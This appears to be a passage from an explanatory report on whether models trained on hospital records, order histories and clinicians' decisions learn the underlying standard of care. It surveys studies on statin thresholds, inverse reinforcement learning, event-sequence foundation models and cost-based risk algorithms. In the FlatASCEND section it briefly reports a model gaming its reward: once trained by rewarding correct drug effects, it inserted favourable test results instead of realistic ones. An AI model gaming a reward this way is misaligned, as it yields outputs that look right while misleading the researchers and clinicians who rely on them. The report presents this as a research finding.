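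Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also propose using two models to find possible mistakes. One would estimate a patient's risk from the doctor's actions after a lung scan, and the other from the scan itself. If the first estimate is low and the second is high, either the doctor has missed a blood clot or the model has misread the image, and someone should look again. This works only if the second model has not learned to rely on the doctor's actions. Otherwise, its estimate will tend to match the doctor's judgment even when the doctor is wrong.

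## Recovering treatment standards from doctors' orders

The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective had learned from records of which patients died. Other researchers study doctors' decisions instead, hoping to recover the standard of care behind them.

Hospitals already write down part of that standard in order sets, menus of tests and treatments that experts compile for a particular condition. Updating them is laborious. Vanderbilt University Medical Center maintains 1,496 of them, according to *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System* (2025), which uses language models to propose updates. Jonathan Chen, a doctor and researcher at Stanford, has worked on compiling such lists automatically from what doctors order.

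### Lists compiled from past orders

*OrderRex* (Chen, Podchiyska and Altman, 2015) describes a system built from a year of hospital records that works like an online shop's "customers also bought" feature. *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions* (Chen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2016) describes a later version, which counts how often two items, such as a diagnosis of pneumonia and an order for an antibiotic, occur within 24 hours of each other in a patient's record. The system can then list the orders that most often follow a diagnosis, or those most distinctive of it.

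The choice matters because doctors follow evidence-based guidelines only 20–80% of the time, according to a figure the 2016 paper cites. Suppose doctors order a recommended test for 20% of patients with pneumonia and 1% of other patients. The test would rank low on a list of common orders but high on a list of distinctive ones, because the odds of ordering it are about 25 times higher with pneumonia. The second list can therefore pick up a norm that most doctors neglect, but it would just as easily pick up a bad habit of a fifth of the doctors.

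Lists learned from records predict doctors' orders better than hand-written order sets do. In *ClinicNet*, Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on the records of 57,624 patients. Doctors went on to place 32% of the orders it suggested, compared with 15% of those in the order sets, while both methods included just under half of the orders that doctors placed. But an order set is meant to offer suitable options, and a doctor who ignores one may be making a mistake. Researchers therefore have to compare the learned lists with something other than doctors' orders to find out whether they reflect the treatment standard.

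### All doctors or the best ones

Jason Ku Wang, Chen and colleagues made such a comparison in 2018 and also asked whose orders a model should learn from. Scope, a Stanford blog, reports that they considered several ways to identify good doctors and chose to compare the number of patients who died within 30 days with the number expected. Of 1,822 clinicians, 397 had clearly fewer deaths than expected and 110 had clearly more. The researchers trained one model on 1,046 patients of low-mortality clinicians, another on 1,046 patients of high-mortality clinicians, and a third on 5,230 patients of all clinicians.

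They then compared the resulting lists with practice guidelines for six common reasons for admission, such as pneumonia and chest pain. The AUROCs against guidelines count an order as positive if the guidelines support it.

| Source of the list | AUROC against guidelines | Average AUROC against care of patients who did better than expected |
|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 0.86–0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low-mortality clinicians | 0.79–0.84 | 0.87 |
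| Hand-written order sets | 0.65–0.77 | 0.78 |

According to Scope, Chen's explanation is that the unusual habits of individual doctors cancel out in a large group. This is plausible, but the group of all clinicians also supplied five times as many patients, and the extra data alone could have produced the better lists. Training on 1,046 patients drawn from all clinicians would have been a fairer test of whether the low-mortality doctors had better habits to learn.

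The AUROCs are also less impressive than they look, because most possible orders have nothing to do with a given illness. The 2016 study had 1,270 candidate orders. Suppose guidelines support 20 of them, and a list puts 100 other orders first and then all 20. Its AUROC would be

(1,250 − 100) / 1,250 = 0.92,

although a doctor who read the first hundred suggestions would not find a single recommended one. The real lists were surely better than this, but a high AUROC can't show how much better.

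Even if a list agreed perfectly with the guidelines, the other orders that doctors commonly place could reflect an unwritten standard or mere habit. Atlas of Science's *OrderRex*, a summary of the 2015 system, asks whether past practice represents "the wisdom of the crowd or the tyranny of the mob". Averaging keeps any mistakes the doctors share, as with the model of bail judges' decisions. Wang, Schuler and colleagues (2018), in *Inpatient Clinical Order Patterns Machine-Learned From Teaching Versus Attending-Only Medical Services*, found that teams with trainees and fully qualified doctors working without them produced similar top orders. This makes it less likely that the patterns are peculiar to one kind of team, but both groups belonged to the same profession and could share its errors.

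One way to test whether a model has learned a norm is to ask professionals to judge its suggestions. *A Data-Driven Algorithm to Recommend Initial Clinical Workup for Outpatient Specialty Referral* describes a model that learned which tests specialists in children's hormone disorders order for new patients, so that the referring doctor could order them in advance. Most of the specialists surveyed called its suggestions for three common conditions clinically appropriate. Their answers are better evidence that the model learned a norm than its AUROC of over 0.9 at predicting actual orders, because the specialists were judging what doctors should order.

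### A blinded test in primary care

In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to judge a much broader model. The researchers had trained it to imitate the diagnoses and orders that primary care clinicians in Philadelphia recorded at visits by patients aged 65 and over. The full dataset covered 707,598 visits. The researchers then tuned a second version on the visits of 25 clinicians whom colleagues had nominated as especially good diagnosticians.

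Ten clinicians reviewed 799 visits without knowing whether the diagnoses and orders came from one of the models or from the patient's actual clinician. They counted the items they disagreed with and those they thought were missing. For diagnoses, both models averaged about 0.3 more disagreements per visit than actual care, well within the limit of one that the researchers had set in advance. For orders, the models averaged 1.3 and 1.4 more, which exceeded the limit. The models suggested more orders, a median of six and eight compared with four in actual care, but they also had more disagreements relative to the number of orders.

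Much of the model's success in predicting diagnoses may come from copying earlier ones. When the researchers removed earlier diagnoses from the input, the model's average AUROC for diagnoses fell from 0.896 to 0.651. A patient with high blood pressure at the last visit usually still has it, so a model can list it correctly without being able to diagnose it.

Orders can be hard to predict even when the standard is clear. US guidance recommends a flu vaccine every year for people of this age, yet the general model predicted orders for a high-dose flu vaccine with an AUROC of only 0.567. The timing of these orders presumably depended on the season and on whether the patient had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

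The reviewers found no significant difference between the general model and the one tuned on the nominated clinicians. As in the Stanford study, the nominated clinicians supplied far less data, and Streiffer and colleagues note that these clinicians may also see different patients. They call their model's suggestions "descriptive norms", meaning reports of what peers would do. In this report's terms, these are regularities, and Streiffer and colleagues accept that some of them, such as a tendency to overlook an illness in one group of patients, should be corrected, not imitated.

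### How quickly order patterns go out of date

Doctors' ordering patterns also change over time. Chen and colleagues listed the most distinctive orders for each diagnosis in 2009 and in 2012, then scored how similar the two lists were from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), giving more weight to orders near the top. Planned chemotherapy scored 0.67, pneumonia 0.35 and joint pain 0.29.

The pneumonia list changed because of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. That year's distinctive orders included flu tests, isolation and the antiviral drug oseltamivir, while by 2012 antibiotics dominated. The underlying norm may hardly have changed, since a doctor who believes in testing for flu during an epidemic would have ordered the test in 2009 and not in 2012. A model that had learned to link the test to epidemics would not have gone out of date, but the association counts did not include whether there was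 an epidemic.

The list for joint pain shifted from tests for arthritis to strong opioid painkillers and laxatives for their side effects. The researchers suspect that these patients had moved from surgical to medical teams. If so, the change would reflect who gave the orders more than a new view of how to treat joint pain. Staff turnover could have similar effects, because around a third of the clinicians placing orders each year had placed none the year before.

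To test how much this matters, the researchers used the first four hours of each hospital stay in 2013 to predict the next 24 hours of orders. Of the top ten suggestions, 30% were right with associations from 2009 and 37% with associations from 2012. Using all four years was no better than using 2012 alone. In a 2017 follow-up, Chen's group found that one month of records from 2012 predicted the 2013 orders better than all of 2009 (an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.88). Older records helped only if the model gave them less weight, with a half-life of about four months, so that a year-old record counted about an eighth as much as a new one. The hand-written order sets scored 0.81, lower than even the 2009 records.

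The four-month figure measures how fast doctors' ordering changes for any reason, including new staff, new drugs and the flu season. It does not measure how long a medical standard lasts, and four months would be very short for one. A model that needs constant retraining to keep up with these changes has probably learned what doctors order more than their reasons for ordering it.

### The risk at which doctors prescribe statins

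Some standards are simple enough that researchers can look for them directly. Doctors prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, to prevent heart attacks and strokes. The drugs have costs and side effects, so treatment makes sense only above some level of risk. In *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior*, Patel, Steinberg and colleagues (2021) tried to infer that level from prescriptions.

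Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors see 100 patients at each of four levels of risk over the next ten years:

| Ten-year risk | Patients who get a statin | Odds of getting one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 1 to 4 |
| 10% | 33 | 1 to 2 |
| 20% | 50 | 1 to 1 |
| 40% | 67 | 2 to 1 |

Doctors treat half of the patients whose risk is 20%, so they seem to be undecided at that level. Of 100 such patients, 20 would fall ill without treatment and 80 would not. If doctors consider treating all 100 neither better nor worse than treating none, they must value the benefit to each of the 20 at four times the burden on each of the 80.

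Patel and colleagues applied this reasoning to 4,705 patients at Stanford from 2009 to 2013, of whom 22.2% received a statin. They calculated each patient's risk with a standard formula published in 2013 and fitted a curve of the same kind as in the example. The curve reached its halfway point at a risk of 23.0%. A patient's chance of treatment equalled the overall rate of 22.2% at a risk of 3.6%. The researchers compared these two risk levels with the guidelines' cutoffs of 5%, 7.5% and 20%, and concluded that doctors had generally agreed with the cutoffs before the expert panel set them.

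This conclusion is too generous. The two reported points determine the whole curve, which is approximately

odds of treatment = (risk / 23%)^0.68.

At a risk of 7.5%, about 32% of patients would get a statin, and at 20%, where the high-risk category begins, about 48% would. Treatment becomes steadily more common as risk rises, with no sudden change near any of the guidelines' cutoffs. Some of the untreated patients at 20% may have refused a statin.

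The 3.6% figure is even weaker, because it depends on which patients the doctors see. In the invented example, the overall treatment rate is 42.5%, which corresponds to a risk of about 15%. If the doctors saw 1,000 patients at the lowest risk instead of 100 and treated each kind of patient as before, the corresponding risk would fall to about 7%. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold has no interpretation in decision theory and offer it only as a reference point.

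It is also doubtful that the doctors were using a risk threshold at all, since the guidelines in force before 2013 set cholesterol targets. Patel and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method can find a threshold even when doctors decide in some other way, and this is useful to a hospital that wants to know how a new alert would fit current practice. But if no doctor uses the threshold, it describes a pattern in their decisions rather than a rule they follow. After the guidelines switched to risk in 2013, the halfway point barely moved, from 23.0% to 23.7%, which shows that the method was tracking what doctors did and not the written standard.

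Variety among patients helps reveal the risk threshold at which doctors treat. If every patient had a risk of either 1% or 90%, and doctors treated only the second group, any threshold in between would fit their decisions. Patients with intermediate risks rule out most of these thresholds. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves more generally that the more uncertain a series of yes-or-no decisions is, the easier it is to identify the preferences behind them.

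### Goals that would make the decisions optimal

Prescribing a statin can be treated as a single decision, but a doctor treating sepsis in intensive care has to decide every few hours how much fluid to give and whether to raise the patient's blood pressure with drugs. Each decision affects the next. Researchers often model such treatment with reinforcement learning. They assign a numerical reward to each situation or action, and an algorithm searches for the policy (a decision for every situation) that produces the most reward over time.

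Inverse reinforcement learning starts from decisions and looks for a reward that would make them optimal. If it succeeded with hospital records, it would recover something close to the purpose of the treatment. A model could then use this purpose to make decisions about a new drug or in a hospital with different equipment, where copying old decisions would not help.

But the same decisions can fit different goals. Suppose a doctor gives fluids whenever a patient's blood pressure is low and stops when it is normal. The doctor may want the patient to survive, may want a normal reading on the monitor, or may want to follow the hospital's protocol and avoid blame. These decisions could be optimal for all three goals. The goals would lead to different decisions if a new drug improved the reading without helping anyone survive.

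An even simpler candidate explanation is a reward of zero everywhere. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that such a reward makes every policy optimal. If nothing the doctor does changes the reward, the recorded decisions are as good as any others. The record therefore fits too many explanations, as the sums do in Kripke's example.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. To choose among them, early methods looked for a reward under which the observed decisions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, which excludes zero. Most later methods assume that people choose well but with some randomness:

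probability of an action ∝ e^(value of the action)

If doctors give antibiotics to 90% of patients in a given condition, the odds are 9 to 1, so giving them must be worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more than not giving them. A reward of zero no longer fits, because it would predict an even split. Patel and colleagues fitted a curve of the same form, with a value that rises with the patient's risk.

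### Allowing for doctors' mistakes

That formula allows for random slips, but not for mistakes that doctors make consistently. If they rarely order a useful test because the hospital's software hides it in a submenu, the method will infer that they don't value the test.

One might hope to infer the goal and the mistakes together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observation alone can't do this. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward into decisions, including all of the person's biases. Any reward at all is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Applied to a doctor, these four pairs would all produce the same records:

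| Goal | How the doctor chooses |
|---|---|
| Patients should recover | Mostly well, with some typical human errors |
| Do exactly what the records show | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Avoid doing what the records show | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| None, since everything has a reward of zero | Does what the records show, whatever the goal |

The last three are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main point is that preferring the simplest explanation, as statisticians usually do, favors them. Describing an absurd pair takes little more than describing the decisions themselves, while a realistic pair has to include both a human goal and a long list of human biases. For any realistic pair, there is also one of similar complexity with the opposite goal, in which a doctor wants patients to die but is systematically bad at bringing it about.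 Simplicity depends on the language used to describe the pairs, so this part of the argument is only partly formal, but Armstrong and Mindermann give good reasons to think it holds in any reasonable language.

Even after absurd explanations of doctors' orders are ruled out, several plausible ones can fit the same records. Suppose doctors prescribe less pain relief to one group of patients. They may care equally about everyone's pain but underestimate that group's, or they may judge it correctly and care less about it. In the first case the standard is equal relief and the records contain errors, whereas in the second, unequal relief is part of what the doctors are aiming at. A model could not determine which explanation is true from the prescriptions alone, even if it had a complete record of them.

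Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers have to add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong. They don't think this is hopeless, because people often agree on when someone else is being irrational, and so must already share such assumptions.

### Settings that narrow the choice

Other researchers have shown that fairly modest assumptions can be enough to infer a reward from people's choices. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if people choose optimally, a researcher who can vary the circumstances in which they act needs only a few experiments to learn their reward as precisely as is theoretically possible. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, allow some randomness in the choices. They show that observing choices in two sufficiently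 different environments, or by two decision-makers who have the same reward but discount the future differently, can identify the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any decision. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions under which two experts suffice.

Hospitals offer some of this variety without an experiment. A hospital with few intensive care beds has to choose among patients whom a hospital with plenty would admit, and its choices reveal priorities that the other hospital's records would not. However, the proofs require both hospitals to have the same goal. If they also have different customs, a model could mistake a local custom for a response to the shortage, or the reverse.

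These results also don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, since the results depend on assuming how people turn goals into decisions. Observing people in new settings rules out more goals only if that process is fixed, because otherwise each new decision can be attributed to another bias. Laidlaw and Russell come closest to the realistic case. They show that, for yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty, one can identify people's exact preferences even if they don't decide optimally. But this still requires some assumption about people's errors, because if every kind of mistake were possible, any preference would fit their decisions.

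### Goals for sepsis treatment

Researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from observed decisions, to model how clinicians treat sepsis and manage breathing machines. Many developers instead write the goal themselves. *medDreamer* (2025), a system for both kinds of treatment, rewards a sepsis policy according to changes in an organ failure score and in lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients, and then according to whether the patient survives. Clinicians set the weights. Doctors can inspect such a goal and object to weights they disagree with, but it is only as good as the chosen measurements, and none of it comes from the standard that the treating doctors were following.

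*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) tries to learn the goal from clinical narratives instead. It belongs to a family of methods that compare whole courses of treatment and fit a reward that ranks the better one higher. These methods don't have to assume that the recorded decisions were good, so they suit imperfect records better than methods that learn only from what doctors do.

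The comparisons then supply the judgment that the orders lack, so what the model learns depends heavily on what they reflect. A patient can die after faultless care or survive a serious mistake. If a narrative makes one course of treatment look better mainly because the patient lived, the model will learn to value survival, a goal developers could have written down themselves. Specialists could check for this by ranking pairs of cases in which the better-treated patient had the worse outcome. The model would have learned something about the standard of care if its learned goal produced similar rankings, but not if it always ranked the survivor's treatment higher.

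## Large models trained on hospital event histories

The statin study looked for the rule behind one kind of decision. A newer type of model learns from everything in the record, including visits, diagnoses, drugs and test results, without labels showing which entries are decisions. If such a model learned medical standards, researchers would not have to look for them one at a time.

### From a hospital stay to a sequence of events

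These models are transformers, the type of network behind language models, but they learn to predict the next entry in a patient's record rather than the next piece of text. Developers first translate each entry into one or more tokens from a fixed list. *Foundation models for electronic health records* (Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which a stay begins with tokens for the patient's race, ethnicity, sex, age and type of admission. Events then follow in order. A laboratory result takes two tokens, one for the kind of test and one for the tenth of all recorded values into which the result falls. To guard against leakage, the researchers placed each result at the time it became available, not when staff drew the blood, and left out the official diagnosis codes, which hospitals finalise only after discharge.

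Epic, the company behind the sepsis model, worked with Microsoft and Yale to train Comet, a similar model, on a far larger dataset of 115 billion events from 118 million patients (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025, *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*). Comet repeatedly generates a likely next event and adds it to the patient's history, which produces one possible future. If 5 of 100 such futures contain a stroke, the predicted risk is 5%. On 78 tasks, Comet generally matched or beat models built for one task each. Some of these tasks concern disease, while others concern the health system, such as predicting how many emergency visits a patient will make next year, or which tests and drugs staff will record at a given visit. *FoMoH* (Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) notes that models trained on health records have performed very well in several clinical applications,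 but that there is little consensus on how useful they could be in practice.

### Why the objective rewards predicting staff

An invented stay of five events shows why a single model learns about both the disease and the hospital.

| Event | What the illness contributes | What staff and the hospital contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency admission | How ill the patient is | Whom the hospital admits |
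| Lactate result in the top tenth | The level of lactate | Whether anyone ordered the test |
| Antibiotic started | Signs of infection | The local protocol and the doctor's suspicion |
| Move to intensive care | How unstable the patient is | Free beds and admission policy |
| Discharge home | Recovery | How early the hospital sends people home |

Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token on its list. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total, over all tokens, of

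loss = −ln(probability given to the token that came next).

Suppose the model learns some physiology and raises the probability of a lactate result in the top tenth from 10% to 30%. Suppose it also learns that this hospital's protocol calls for antibiotics after a high lactate result, and raises the probability of an antibiotic from 30% to 90%. Each change triples the probability, so each lowers the loss by ln 3, or about 1.1, when the predicted event occurs. The training objective therefore rewards learning about the body and the protocol equally, and would reward learning which nights the intensive care unit is full in the same way.

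The objective also rewards learning how often staff depart from a standard. If the protocol requires antibiotics but staff give them next in only 70% of such cases, the model minimizes its average loss by assigning them a probability of 70%. If staff comply 80% of the time by day and 50% at night, the model can lower its loss further by using the time of day, which is already quite informative in hospital records. A perfect next-event model would therefore reproduce the lapses along with the rule, without any training signal that identifies them as lapses.

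### Inserting a drug into the record

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *FlatASCEND*, trained a small event model on MIMIC-IV, a public dataset from a Boston hospital, and tested what it had learned about drugs. They copied a patient's history up to a treatment decision, inserted a drug into one copy and a different medication into the other, and had the model continue each copy many times. They compared the continuations for ten drug effects, with 500 patients for each.

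The model got the direction of some effects right, such as steroids raising blood sugar and diuretics lowering potassium. But it also showed insulin, which doctors give to lower blood sugar, raising it by nearly as much as steroids did. In the records, an insulin order is a sign that a clinician has found high blood sugar, so the model continues the history with high blood sugar.

The researchers counted six of the ten directions as correct, hardly more than chance would give. Two of those six reflect who receives the drug more than what it does. Drugs that raise blood pressure, for instance, were associated with more deaths because staff give them to the sickest patients. Yet nine of the ten differences were statistically significant, so the model responded consistently to the drugs. It had learned what tends to accompany each drug in the record, which is sometimes the drug's effect and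 sometimes the reason for giving it.

When the researchers shuffled the order of a patient's earlier events, the effects of steroids and diuretics roughly halved, while insulin's wrong effect stayed about the same. This suggests that the correct effects were not all luck, since the model apparently used the individual patient's history for those two but a blanket association for insulin. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model further by directly rewarding correct effects. It got all three comparisons right before this training and none afterwards, because it had learned to insert favourable test results instead of realistic ones.

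The insulin error partly reflects a norm, since doctors are supposed to treat high blood sugar. Researchers could test for the norm by reversing the experiment, inserting a high reading and checking whether the model predicts insulin. They could then add a repeat test showing that the reading was a laboratory error and check whether the predicted probability of insulin falls.

### Patterns created by data collection

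Some patterns in a record come from neither the illness nor a decision about treatment. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025), Shmatko, Jung and colleagues found several such patterns in Delphi-2M, a model that predicts more than 1,000 diseases from a person's earlier diagnoses, sex, weight, smoking and drinking. They trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that combines people's own reports with records from family doctors, hospitals and registries. Not every source was available for every participant.

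A hospital diagnosis also shows that the dataset includes the person's hospital records. For diseases that appear only in such records, Delphi-2M predicts rates on average ten times higher in people with other hospital diagnoses. For septicaemia, a dangerous infection of the blood that hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the predicted rate is eight times higher. Shmatko and colleagues conclude that the model has learned patterns that "reflect only the data-collection process". They add that some of these associations may be real, and people who have already been in hospital probably do get septicaemia more often. The eightfold difference combines this higher risk with the effect of data collection, and they don't estimate how much each contributes.

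UK Biobank's records also reflect how it recruited people. Participants mostly joined between the ages of 40 and 70, and the data include no deaths before enrolment. Recorded mortality therefore jumps from zero on the day of enrolment, and a model can wrongly attribute the jump to whatever staff wrote down that day. Shmatko and colleagues caution against treating the influences they found as causal.

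Delphi-2M was also tested, unchanged, on 1.9 million people in Denmark, whose diagnoses came from a national hospital register. Its average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar British test. Because the Danish diagnoses all came from one kind of source, the clue about missing records should have been much less useful there. The small drop suggests that most of the model's predictive ability doesn't depend on that clue.

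### Concepts inside the network

Researchers have also studied the internal activity of event models to see how they represent patients. At each layer, a network's activity is a long list of numbers, and a single number usually helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Researchers hope that each feature responds to one recognisable thing.

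*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, applies this method to a transformer trained on MIMIC-IV. The researchers interpreted the features with help from a language model. They report that the transformer had learned a clinical ontology, an organised set of medical concepts, that differs from the official disease codes (the International Classification of Diseases, or ICD). Some single features seem to match known syndromes. The researchers also used activation patching, which changes the activity in one part of a network and measures the effect further on. They found measurable effects along the paths by which simpler features appear to combine into syndromes. The features also agreed with groups of ICD diagnoses that they had held back as a check.

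This is evidence that an event model can learn clinical concepts as well as which codes follow which. Such concepts help prediction because the same illness can appear as a fever in one record and as low blood pressure in another. But an organised set of concepts is not a standard of care. A feature for sepsis may show how the model recognises the illness, but not whether the patient should get antibiotics within the hour or whether a doctor who waited made a mistake.

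The difference from the ICD could arise because the model groups illnesses in a medically sensible way that the codes miss, or because it groups those that share a ward and a set of tests. In Delphi-2M, diseases clustered partly by which source had recorded them.

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, did a similar analysis of their own model. Features at the input responded to about three kinds of token on average, and features six layers deeper responded to about 30. One deep feature responded to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, a combination that staff use to sedate patients on ventilators. This feature represents something clinicians do, so it is closer to a standard of care than a feature for a disease would be. But the list of drugs doesn't show whether the model distinguishes patients who need sedation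 from those who get too much.

Individual features are also unstable: when the researchers trained the autoencoder from three random starting points, only 21% of the features recurred. The features also leave out information. Features from the first 48 hours of a stay predicted death with an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.914 for the network's full activity and 0.864 for a simple count of events. Features from the whole stay reached 0.997, but by then the record may contain orders for comfort care, which are a very strong sign that the patient will die.

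### Moving a model to another hospital

Hospitals share many medical standards but differ in their customs, so a model that relies on local custom should do worse at another hospital. Burkhart and colleagues trained their model on MIMIC-IV stays from 2008 to 2019 and tested it on stays at the University of Chicago from 2020 to 2022. The table gives AUROCs for predictions from the first 24 hours. For intensive care and ventilation, they counted only patients who had not already received them.

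| Outcome | Boston | Chicago, no adjustment | Chicago, after tuning on Boston outcomes | Chicago, after further tuning on local stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.902 | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.783 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Move to intensive care | 0.795 | 0.529 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Mechanical ventilation | 0.853 | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.808 |

The model's predictions of death transferred well, but its predictions of who would go to intensive care were little better than guessing. Burkhart and colleagues suggest that death is distinct and well documented everywhere, while intensive care and ventilation depend on local policy, free beds and pandemic triage. The last column supports this explanation, since tuning on about 7,000 Chicago stays greatly improved predictions of those two staff decisions but slightly worsened predictions of death and long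 stays.

A shortage of beds can't be the whole explanation. If Chicago's doctors had ranked patients as Boston's did and only set a higher threshold for admission, the model would still have put most of the admitted patients near the top, and its AUROC would have stayed high. Differences in the records may have contributed. The average Chicago stay produced 405 tokens in its first day, compared with 97 in Boston. The patients also differed, and a program trained on Boston stays classed nearly half of the Chicago stays as abnormal. Yet among the stays it classed as normal, the model's AUROC for intensive care was only 0.556.

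Differences in how hospitals record events can by themselves make a model's predictions fail. When Sainsbury and colleagues tested their Boston model on data from 208 other hospitals, its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, rose from 6.3 to 776. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in the vocabulary would have scored 220. The Boston model did worse because it often gave high probability to the wrong tokens, mainly because diagnoses made up 18.1% of the tokens in the new data but only 1.5% in Boston. After about half an hour of further training, its perplexity fell to 27.4.

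Other models have transferred better. *SparseEHR* (2026) describes a model trained on the diagnoses and procedures of about 50 million people. Without any adjustment, its top ten predictions included 46% of the diagnoses at a MIMIC-IV patient's next visit, a larger share than recent public models achieved. Many of the diagnoses it predicted correctly could be long-term illnesses that appear at every visit, which also helped the primary care model in Philadelphia. This result and Delphi-2M's Danish result suggest that patterns of disease transfer better than patterns of staff decisions.

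A model's failure to transfer to another hospital is weak evidence that it hasn't learned the standard of care. A doctor who moved from Boston to Chicago in spring 2020 might have been bad at predicting who would go to intensive care, even while knowing who needed it. A successful transfer could rest on habits that hospitals share. Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Prediction* that administrative, billing and regulatory requirements shaped American electronic records more than clinical reasoning did. A model that had learned national billing practice would also transfer well between American hospitals.

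### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct test, the inductive bias probe, which examines the assumptions that shape how a trained model learns something new from a few examples. The paper's coauthors include Mullainathan and Rambachan, the economists who studied bail judges.

The researchers start with a theory of what matters in an input, which assigns every possible input to a "state". In the board game Othello, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the resulting position. They label each state 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the model on a few examples with these labels, and see what it predicts for other inputs. They repeat this with many labellings. A model that has learned the theory should usually give the same answer to two inputs in the same state, even if the moves came in a different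 order, and should often give different answers to inputs in different states. Because the labels are random, the model can't succeed by remembering an answer from its original training.

Vafa and colleagues tried the probe on Othello, movement along a short line and planetary orbits, but not on medical records. Their orbit model predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. But when they fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed for each sample of solar systems. The Othello transformer's top predicted move was legal about 90% of the time. On the probe's two measures, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

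The Othello models tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. Predicting the next move doesn't require telling these boards apart. An event model could likewise fail to distinguish between patients. If doctors order the same scan for a suspected clot and a suspected tumour, training a model to predict the scan does little at that point to teach it the difference between the two reasons for ordering it.

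Changes to a model's design can prevent such failures. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave the orbit model positions as continuous numbers instead of thousands of separate tokens, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. With a long history as input, the new model fitted an ellipse to the whole path. When the researchers restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the force. But they knew in advance that a planet's next position depends only on its recent ones. A hospital model can't discard old entries so freely, because an allergy recorded ten years ago may rule out today's antibiotic.

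### What a hospital version would require

A hospital version of the probe would need an agreed way to assign each patient history to a state. Medicine as a whole doesn't have one, so a narrow standard would be more practical. Suppose a guideline recommends a certain antibiotic for patients with a suspected infection and low blood pressure, unless they are allergic to it. These three yes-or-no conditions give eight states. Clinicians would have to classify several thousand histories, and the records would have to show whether each condition was met. Blood pressure is usually recorded, but a doctor's suspicion of infection often appears only as an order, so the clinicians might need to read the notes.

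The researchers would then need histories that match on all three conditions but differ in hospital, hour and length of record. They would also need histories that look alike but differ in one condition, such as the allergy. After fine-tuning the model on random labels for the eight states, they could check whether its answers depend on the conditions or on the surface features. Running the same test on an untrained copy of the network would show how much the original training contributed.

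Researchers should also sort the same patients by what staff usually do next and see which grouping fits the model's answers better. The two groupings overlap whenever doctors follow the guideline, so the patients who help distinguish them are those whose doctors tend to depart from it. If the model treats these patients like others in the same guideline state, it has learned to use the guideline's conditions. Because the labels are random, the probe can't show whether the model would also choose the right treatment.

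## Health costs and factual descriptions used as labels

A model can miss a norm because of surface cues in its input, such as a stock phrase or the hour of a blood test, or because of the label it is trained to predict. If the label records something other than what the institution cares about, the model can predict it accurately from relevant facts and still give bad advice. The best-known example is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care.

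### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems want to give them to the patients who would benefit most, and they assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. The industry estimates that such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

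The algorithm took in a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not the patient's race. It predicted the patient's total medical costs for the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider others in the top 45%.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic enrolment, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

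This happened because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. The algorithm gave low scores to patients who cost little because they couldn't get to appointments, even though trouble getting care is a good reason to offer someone a nurse.

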